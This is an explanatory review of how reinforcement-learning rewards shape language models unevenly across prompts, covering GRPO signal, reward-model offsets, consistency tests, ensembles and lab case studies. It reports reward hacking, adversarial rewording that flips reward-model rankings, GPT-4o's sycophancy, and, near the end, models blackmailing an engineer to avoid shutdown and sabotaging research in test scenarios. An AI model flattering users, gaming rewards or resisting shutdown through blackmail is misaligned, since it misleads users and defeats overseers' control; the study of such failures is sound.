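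The theorem also implies that an accurate reward model may work poorly for training, because accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks answers correctly, while variance depends on how far apart it scores them. To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained five others to imitate it. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance version by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. They tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each. The low-variance version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

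However, in a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. In the first experiment, an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

GRPO avoids part of this problem because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 therefore get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1. However, GRPO enlarges a small gap even when the gap comes from an error in the score. It also cannot use an exact tie, and ties are common when the reward is pass or fail.

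### Eight answers and five criteria

Suppose the policy gives $G$ independent answers to a prompt, each with probability $p$ of passing. The group provides no signal if all the answers pass or all fail, and the probability of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers and a pass rate of 1%, the chance that a group provides no signal is $0.99^8$ plus a negligible amount, or about 92%. With a pass rate of 50%, it is under 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt with a 99% pass rate also provides no signal in about 92% of groups, but the policy has little left to learn from that prompt.

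If the pass rate stays at 1%, a prompt that comes up ten times in training has a 45% chance of never producing a success. Whether the policy starts to improve on that prompt then depends largely on luck. In about half of all pairs of training runs, one would produce a success and the other would not. With the same reward, results could therefore differ between runs as well as between prompts.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives how much a group contributes when some of its answers pass and others fail. If $k$ of the $G$ answers pass, the GRPO update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the average direction that favours the passing answers minus the average direction that favours the failing ones. That factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.50 when four of eight answers pass and 0.33 when only one does. A single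 success is therefore quite informative, and hard prompts contribute little mainly because most of their groups contain no successes. Averaged over all groups, the factor is about 18 times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 1%.

Some developers use a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. This raises the ratio to about 25, so the variant favours prompts of medium difficulty even more. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that ordinary GRPO raised the pass rate on the hardest prompts, while the variant stalled on them. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or harm another, as it can in a language model.

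They also applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would provide no signal. Larger groups help but take more compute. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes 69 answers to have an even chance of getting at least one right.

More criteria can help too. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria with pass rates of 1%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, and that whether an answer meets one doesn't affect its chance of meeting another.

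| Pass rate of the criterion | Groups of eight in which it varies | Share of the variance in the total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 83% | 26% |
| 50% | 99% | 40% |
| 80% | 83% | 26% |
| 95% | 34% | 8% |

All eight total scores are equal in only about 0.2% of groups, so almost every group now contributes to training. But scores on the hard criterion, which the policy meets 1% of the time, still differ in only 8% of groups, the same as when it was the only criterion. Adding criteria doesn't make the policy more likely to meet the hard one, so most of the updates concern the other four. If the hard criterion is that an answer about chest pain tells the reader when to call an ambulance, the answers may become clearer and better organised without including that advice.

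Adding other criteria also weakens the signal from a rare success. When the hard criterion is the whole reward and one answer in eight meets it, that answer's advantage is 3.0 higher than the others'. In the five-criterion total, meeting it adds only about 1.3 on average, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the other criteria increase. A developer could give hard criteria more weight, but this would not help when no answer meets them.

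This example may be too pessimistic, because real criteria are often related. If one criterion requires a correct first step and another a correct final answer, improvement on the first may make the second easier to meet. A rubric can then lead the policy to a success it would almost never find with a pass-or-fail reward. Criteria about tone or layout are unlikely to help like this. So when a rubric improves results on hard prompts, it is worth checking whether the policy now meets the hard criterion or only the easy ones.

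### What happens to prompts without a signal

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes measuring the share of prompts whose rewards differ within a group of responses. Reporting this share separately for each subject or type of request would show where the model can learn from the reward.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several ways to handle groups with no variance in reward. DAPO discards them and samples others, while GRESO tries to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Both methods save computation but provide no training signal for the prompts they leave out. RL-ZVP keeps these groups and creates a signal from how uncertain the policy was about each token.

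Discarding groups can also increase the differences between tasks. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that tasks with many prompts that give no signal get a much smaller share of each training batch than developers intended. Its method restores the intended shares and gives more weight to tasks that are weak or improving slowly. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and three kinds of reasoning puzzle, the method raised both worst-task and average accuracy. It also reached set levels of worst-task accuracy in half as many steps as other methods.

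The test also showed a trade-off between better average behaviour and more even behaviour. A setting in *Multi-Task GRPO* controls how strongly training favours weak tasks. Of the two values tested, the higher gave better accuracy on the worst task and the lower gave a better average. Both values beat the other methods on both measures, so the two could be improved together up to a point. The gain came from changing how much each task counted, while the reward for each answer stayed the same.

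### Scores without a common zero

The second cause of uneven learning applies to reward models trained on preferences. Their training loss stays the same if the scores of all answers to a prompt $x$ shift by the same amount, $c(x)$. The data cannot determine this offset, so it may differ arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, also leaves this offset undetermined. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for DPO's implied reward, which includes a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared.

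These offsets cause problems when training compares answers to different prompts. Suppose a batch contains two answers to a medical question and two to a legal one, and one answer in each pair is better by 0.4.

| Answer | Score | Score minus batch average | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, worse | 3.0 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Medical, better | 3.4 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Legal, worse | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
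| Legal, better | 1.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

If the training program subtracts the batch's average reward, it makes the worse medical answer more likely and the better legal one less likely. If it subtracts each prompt's own average, it makes the better answer more likely in both cases.

Adding a constant offset to every reward for a prompt changes neither the expected gradient nor the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The errors from the batch average would therefore cancel out with enough samples, but they add noise to training, which can matter when a run samples only a few answers per prompt. PPO's second network removes much of this noise if its predictions are good. GRPO removes the offset completely by subtracting the group's average.

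In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a per-prompt baseline to PPO. Before reinforcement learning, they had the fine-tuned model write up to five answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward model. During training, they subtracted the average of these scores from the score of each new answer. This cancels any $c(x)$, so the reward measures how much better the new answer scores than the earlier ones did on average.

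In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, another reward model scored the new method's answers higher than ordinary PPO's in 54% of cases on a dialogue dataset, 74% on a summarisation one and 52% on a safety one. With only one baseline answer per prompt, the dialogue figure was 49%, probably because a single score is a noisy baseline.

Shen and colleagues also split the prompts by whether the original model scored low or high on them. On all three datasets, contrastive rewards tended to increase the gains on the low-scoring prompts. They conclude that the method leads to a "more balanced and effective policy". This is some of the most direct evidence that changing how training uses a reward can make its effects more even across prompts, without adding new criteria.

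The evidence has weaknesses, however. The paper shows the comparison only as plotted distributions and gives no figures for the size of the difference. A low score may also reflect a low $c(x)$ as well as poor answers, so the low-scoring prompts may not be the ones where the model did worst. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's theory that the method gives less weight to difficult tasks. In any case, a baseline can only remove an offset. If every answer to a prompt scores 2, subtracting 2 makes every score zero, which still gives the policy nothing to learn from.

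### Choosing prompts by their scores

A developer might leave out any prompts from which the model learns little. Two studies from 2025 selected prompts by their reward scores and reached opposite conclusions about which to keep.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million and found no improvement. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the team read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that exploited the reward model.

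They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. Because score distributions differed between subjects, they normalised the scores within each subject before choosing. On the harder of two test sets, this selection raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. With a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results than keeping 10%.

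The large model gained between 1.8 and 2.9 points on the four skills where it had scored lowest (science and mathematics, logical reasoning, language processing and unfamiliar tasks). Its scores on the other four changed by between −0.7 and +1.0. Selection therefore seems to have made the model both better and more even across skills. But this pattern did not appear on the easier test set when the team trained the model on mathematics and coding before applying selection, so the results for single skills may be partly due to chance.

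Xiao and colleagues found that training on the easiest prompts worked best. They had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each prompt several times and used the average score of the answers to measure the prompt's difficulty. They then trained each model with DPO on its own best and worst answers. For the model based on Llama 3.1, training on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised the win rate on a standard benchmark from 18% to 24%, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 30%. Training on the easiest 30% raised it to 39%, compared with 34% for the full set. Using better preferred answers for the hard prompts, including some from a much larger model, did not beat training on the full set.

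Average raw scores are a questionable measure of difficulty because offsets can differ between prompts. Still, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched the ranking in over 85% of the cases Xiao and colleagues checked. Reward scores can therefore be partly comparable across prompts in practice, even though preference training doesn't guarantee it.

Both findings may be right. In the ByteDance study, a high score was often a sign of reward hacking, so removing high-scoring prompts removed bad training signals. The smaller models in the other study may have been unable to learn from hard prompts. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rates were nearly equal, at 34.3% after training on hard prompts and 34.8% after training on easier ones. But they report only overall win rates, which training on easy prompts could raise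 while leaving the model just as weak on hard ones.

### When the reward is noise

What the model can already do also determines how much harm a bad reward does. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematical problems or logic puzzles, with rewards that were correct, random or deliberately wrong. Some of their accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

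| Model and test | Before tuning | Correct reward | Random reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 (mathematics) | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, Operation (newly defined symbols) | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen, Cipher (codes) | 4.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

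The correct reward improved both models on every test, but by very different amounts. Qwen's gains on the logic tests ranged from 5.6 to 62.4 points. Early in training on the logic puzzles, the model often got every answer wrong, so few prompts in a batch had any reward variance. With the random reward, Qwen's accuracy rose by 26 points on Operation and fell by 12.5 points on BBH, even though it trained on the same puzzles for all its logic tests.

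A random reward has high variance but no information about quality, so its expected gradient is zero. Any improvement must come from another feature of the training. Wu and colleagues suggest that almost any training can bring out an ability the model already has, while an unfamiliar task requires a correct reward. They measure familiarity by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, so Operation counts as familiar to Qwen even though Qwen's accuracy before tuning was lower on Operation than on BBH.

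A simpler explanation for Qwen's results in mathematics is that it had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. But it never did so for Operation, where random and wrong rewards also helped, so memorisation cannot explain all the gains. Familiarity doesn't always predict whether a reward will help either. Wu and colleagues count counterfactual puzzles as familiar to both models, yet the wrong reward lowered both models' accuracy on them.

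## Do reward models judge similar prompts alike, and do several judge better than one?

Many prompts look almost the same but need different answers. If a reward model can't tell such prompts apart, it will favour the wrong answer on some of them, and training will pass the mistake on to the policy. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called Contrast Instructions for this fault.

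### Two similar prompts with different answers

Each test item has two similar prompts, each with an answer that people preferred. One item pairs a question about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) with a question about those in additive models (red, green and blue). Shen and colleagues drew the items from existing datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They kept only pairs of prompts that were close in wording but not equivalent.

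The test has two measures. Response consistency fixes the prompt and varies the answer. The reward model passes if, for the subtractive question, it scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" above "red, green and blue". Instruction consistency fixes the answer and varies the prompt. The reward model passes if it scores "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher as an answer to the subtractive question than as an answer to the additive one. The average results, in per cent, were:

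| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 7B reward model, trained on one task | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B reward model, trained on all four tasks | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| 7B reward model, trained on contrast pairs | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Humans | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The ordinary reward models did little better than guessing. Training on all four tasks together did not help, possibly because the tasks have little in common. The human figures are rough because they come from a majority vote by three of the authors on 100 examples.

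Instruction consistency is a harsh test of a reward model because it compares scores across two prompts. Preference training doesn't determine the offset shared by all of a prompt's scores, so a reward model could rank the answers to every prompt perfectly and still fail. GRPO removes this offset, so the failure need not harm training. Failing response consistency is more serious, because the reward model then scores the wrong answer above the right one on the same prompt.

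On ordinary test data, the same kind of reward model picked the better answer 75.6% of the time. Ordinary pairs often contain one answer that is worse by almost any standard, so a reward model can choose correctly without relying much on the prompt. In a contrast pair, both answers are good, and which one is better depends only on the prompt. Training on contrast pairs raised response consistency by more than 10 points but ordinary accuracy by only one, to 76.6%, so a test of ordinary accuracy alone would largely miss the improvement.

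Shen and colleagues then trained two policies on questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites, one with a standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one trained on contrast pairs. Human raters assessed both policies' answers to 500 questions. The more consistent reward model raised usefulness from 50.9% to 57.8%, but relevance stayed at about 92% and factuality at about 50%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for longer conversations.

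These gains are averages from one policy per reward model, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. The experiment suggests that a more consistent reward model produces a more useful policy. But the 500 questions were a random sample rather than pairs of similar prompts, so it doesn't show whether that policy is better at telling similar prompts apart.

### Deleting the question

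The reward models in that test are old and fairly small. Later ones do much better on standard benchmarks, but some still make little use of the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a policy write 16 solutions to each math problem and a reward model choose one. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy was 64.4% without this selection and 66.5% with it. When the reward model saw the solutions without the problem, accuracy was still 66.1%.

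Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. But the 0.4 points lost by deleting the problem were about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had gained. With a weaker policy and a different reward model, choosing among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the problem and to only 32.2% without it, a loss of more than a quarter of the gain.

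Mismatched problems did affect the reward models' scores. When Xu and colleagues paired solutions with the wrong problems, the weaker policy's accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below its accuracy without selection. Changing the numbers in a problem also tended to alter the scores more than deleting the problem did.

The reward model can score worked solutions without seeing the problem, perhaps because a solution usually repeats the problem's important figures. It would have less information if the right answer depended on a detail that the response doesn't repeat. Advice about a medicine, for instance, may read equally well whether or not the person asking is pregnant.

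### Rewording the same content

The opposite fault is to change the verdict when nothing important has changed. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models for this. It used RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It altered the text in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing it, adding typos or putting quotation marks around it.

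Some small changes had large effects. In the original mathematical items, the result was always in a box in the correct answer and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so high accuracy on the original items had apparently depended partly on the box.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. They compared it with a standard one on four kinds of prompt (accuracy in per cent):

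| Kind of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrase training made the reward model less sensitive to every kind of alteration, including kinds it had not trained on. Answers produced using the paraphrase-trained reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using the standard one. But its accuracy still varied almost as much across kinds of prompt. On altered text, average accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.6% and accuracy in the worst group of prompts rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but the gap between the best and worst groups stayed at 24 to 25 points. On safety prompts, the paraphrase-trained model was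 less accurate than the standard one even when the text had been altered.

More recent reward models remain vulnerable to deliberate rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which rank near the top of RewardBench. For each pair of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly, a program found the words that most affected the scores, and GPT-4o replaced them without changing the meaning. The program repeated this until the reward model scored the worse answer higher, up to a limit of 15 rounds. This reversed 38% and 41% of the two models' correct rankings on a dataset about harmless answers, and 63% and 64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

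The researchers also tried a cruder method, adding a sentence to the worse answer that called it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better answer. This reversed about a third of the correct judgements on harmlessness and 72% to 85% of those on TruthfulQA. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because a false warning does make an answer worse.

All these figures describe a worst case, because the program kept searching for a version that would make the reward model reverse its ranking. The TruthfulQA figures also cover only a small part of that dataset, because both models ranked just 28% of the pairs correctly to begin with. Ordinary rewording would surely cause fewer reversals. But reinforcement learning also searches for wording that scores well, so a weakness that ordinary users rarely trigger could still matter in training.

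The researchers repaired some of the damage without retraining the reward models, by training a small add-on that corrects the scores using features of the reward model's internal activity. For the two Skywork models, it restored between 20.5% and 59.3% of the judgements that paraphrasing had reversed, depending on the model and dataset.

### Reward models with the same accuracy but different preferences

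If reward models make mistakes on different prompts, averaging several of them (an ensemble) might cancel the mistakes out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes.

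The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on test data that resembled their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

They differed much more when choosing between new answers. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different favourites more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been between answers of similar quality, but each reward model also rated its own favourites highly, while those from other pretraining runs rated them much lower. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the preference data do not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers.

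As reinforcement learning trained a policy on one reward model, different reward models' rankings of its answers became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was low. The policy was adapting to its own reward model's scoring, which only partly matched that of the others. Repeating the process with new seeds, including for the reward model, could therefore produce a policy that behaves differently, even if the new reward model was equally accurate. Averaging several reward models should reduce this variation.

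### What ensembles improved

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. Some combined models from the same pretraining run, and others combined models from different runs. In one test, they used the reward to pick the best of several sampled summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether that summary beat the one the policy would have written without selection. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from the same pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from different runs.

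Different ways of combining the scores gave similar results. The plain average was usually among the best, but more cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, did slightly better for summaries with smaller models.

Cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, can fail when reward models' scores are offset from one another. Suppose one reward model scores answers to a prompt between 5 and 6, and another scores them between 0 and 1. The lowest score then always comes from the second model, so the first has no influence. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps each reward model's scores close to zero. Averaging does not have this problem when the answers being compared are for the same prompt, because the offsets shift every answer's average by the same amount.

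Ensembles also made reward hacking less common during reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. With enough training, the larger reward model's scores began to fall while the training objective kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, still often with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and least with ensembles whose members came from different runs. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more hacking than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can share their errors and so overstate how well training has gone.

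Some bad habits appeared with every kind of reward:

- In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, and preferred answers had no more of them than rejected ones. After training, about half of the policy's answers did. This happened with three of the five reward models and also with their ensemble.
- Summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled in length.
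- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Why reward models share errors

Developers make a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained network on a fairly small set of comparisons, about 22,000 in the dialogue experiment. The model learns to score answers like those in the set, but its scores for other kinds of answer depend heavily on how the pretrained network already represents text. Two reward models from the same pretraining run start with identical representations, so if one wrongly scores an off-topic answer as helpful, the other is likely to do so too.

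Pretraining again with a new seed changes the network's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. But Eisenstein and colleagues kept the network design, the source of the text and the preference data the same, so their reward models could still share many errors. They also point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but tend to underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy to produce outputs that far from the data, where all the reward models may make the same error.

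Other studies disagree about which stage of training contributes most to reward models' biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the claim in its title with controlled training experiments. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which examines biases that depend on short added text, puts more weight on preference training. It found that different base models began with distinct biases, but the reward models built on them converged on similar ones. Both explanations may be right for different biases. If so, combining reward models with different base models would not be enough to remove bias when they all learn from the same preferences.

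Even judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model with the average judgement of four language models from different families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so this is not a clean test of independent judges. That model's changing judgements could have raised the average even if the other three judges' ratings had stayed low.

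### When averaging helps

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain mathematically when an average of reward models should work. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the proxy used in training. For the best policy under the KL penalty, the change in true reward on a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\left(r^*(x,y),\ \frac{e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}\right).$$

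The fraction is the factor by which tuning multiplies the probability of an answer. The covariance is positive if tuning tends to make better answers more likely, and negative if it tends to favor worse ones. The loss from using a proxy is the difference between this covariance and the one obtained with $r^*$ in place of $\tilde r$. An error in the proxy therefore does the most damage when it raises the scores of bad answers, and a smaller $\beta$ magnifies the error's effect.

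Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a short, accurate answer with a true reward of 1 or a long, vague answer with a true reward of 0. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose five reward models score the short answer correctly but may give the long one the wrong score.

| Errors on the long answer | Average score, short answer | Average score, long answer | Short answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
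| None | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| +3, +2.5, +2, +1.5, +1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |

In the second row, the reward models' errors cancel completely when averaged. A policy tuned on the first of these models alone would give the short answer only 27% of the time. In the third row, every reward model overrates the long answer, so averaging them is no better than using a typical one. Tuning then makes the policy worse than it was before, when half its answers were short.

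Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of reward models $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy tuned on $r^*$. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many reward models. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent and that their errors average out to zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call these assumptions mild and leave the effects of systematic bias to future work, but the habits that survived ensembling in the 2023 experiments are hard to reconcile with the assumptions.

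A shared bias can also make alignment uneven. Suppose the long answer is better on another prompt, with a true reward of 1 against 0 for the short answer. The reward models in the third row would give the long answer an average score of 3, and the tuned policy would choose it 95% of the time. The bias toward long answers helps on this prompt but does harm on the first, and adding more reward models with the same bias would change neither result.

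### Errors that are partly shared

Judges' errors are usually partly shared and partly independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the individual part, which is why extra judges add little when their errors are correlated. For example, suppose one answer is truly better than another by 1 point, and each judge's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1. In the first case, the errors are independent. In the second, half the variance is shared, so any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

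| Number of judges | Error variance, independent | Better answer wins | Error variance, half shared | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 76% | 1.00 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 94% | 0.60 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 84% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 84% |

With half-shared errors, most of the possible benefit comes from the first five judges, and the next fifteen add less than two percentage points.

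Disagreement between judges depends only on the individual part of their errors, so it is not a reliable sign of how accurate their average is. In this example, five judges with half-shared errors disagree half as much as five independent ones (a variance of 0.4 against 0.8), although their average is less accurate. If five judges all give an answer 7 out of 10, it may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and all five overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to tell which from the judges' scores alone.

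Some outside check is therefore necessary. But if that check is a single stronger judge, any error in its score makes all the other judges seem wrong by the same amount, which looks exactly like an error they share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge.

Shared errors matter more as the search for high-scoring answers widens. If the average score selects the best of $K$ answers, the selected answer's score will on average exceed its true quality by at most

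$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the average error and any offset for the whole prompt is left out. With one judge and 16 answers, this limit is about 2.4 points in the example above. With an unlimited number of half-shared judges and 256 answers, it is the same. This is an upper limit, so the actual overstatement may be smaller, but the wider search can cancel out the whole advantage of the extra judges.

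### Less noise, but no new qualities

Ensembles can raise the average quality of a policy's answers while making that quality less even across subjects. Suppose judges make independent errors on cooking questions but half-shared errors on medical ones. One judge picks the better answer 76% of the time in both subjects. Five judges together pick it 94% of the time on cooking and 82% on medicine. The average rises by 12 points, but a 12-point gap opens between the subjects.

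Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues hint at this. Ensembles brought only small gains when used to train a model to write factually accurate summaries, and the researchers suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little. But the published win rates are averages for each task, so they do not show whether ensembles helped most on the prompts where single reward models had done worst.

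An ensemble cannot measure a quality that all its members ignore, such as whether an answer about chest pain says when to call an ambulance. Fifty reward models trained on the judgments of people who looked only for clarity and friendliness would estimate those two qualities more precisely than one model, but would barely reward the policy for mentioning the ambulance. Adding one scorer that checked only for this advice could do more good than the other fifty, even if it made more mistakes than any of them. A rubric can add such criteria.

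## Has uneven alignment been seen in models from the large laboratories?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of models that behaved well on some prompts and badly on others. OpenAI traces one failure to a new reward signal that weakened an existing one. Anthropic traces another to safety training that was almost entirely conversations and left out tasks that use tools. In other cases, a faulty reward on a narrow set of prompts changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

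### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

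The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings were often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them.

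A signal like this can make some answers worse without harming others. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 0.6 and user ratings a weight of 0.4 (OpenAI does not publish the real weights). When someone asks for a program, both signals score working code above broken code, so the combined reward does too. When someone describes a rash plan to quit a job, the primary reward might score a candid answer 0.5 points above an encouraging one, while user ratings score the encouraging answer 1 point higher. The combined reward is then 0.1 points higher for the encouraging answer, and a test of coding ability would not reveal the change.

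OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its evaluations before release measured it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision.

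The user trial had a weakness because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this then looks like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings.

The reward signals were therefore badly combined, which counts against the view that any extra signal helps. OpenAI still argues in the same post that more comprehensive signals produce better models, though each signal has its quirks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change what the feedback measures but not necessarily add more signals.

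The diagnosis is only OpenAI's early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison that removed the user ratings and kept the other changes, and it notes that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It also gave no rates of sycophancy for different kinds of prompt. The case is clear evidence that alignment can change from one version of a model to the next. It is weaker evidence that alignment varies from prompt to prompt, because the only support for that is the contrast between good results on standard tests and bad behaviour in personal conversations.

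### Safety training that did not carry over to agentic tasks

In an agentic task, the model acts through tools, for example by sending emails or editing files. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional agentic scenarios. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude's safety training had not prevented such actions.

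They considered three explanations for the blackmail. The rewards for good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, other parts of the training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think the gaps were largely to blame. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour came from ordinary chats and included no agentic tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat.

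Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science-fiction stories about badly behaved AI. One test supports this: Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is also a case of inconsistency, because the name should not affect the model's behavior.

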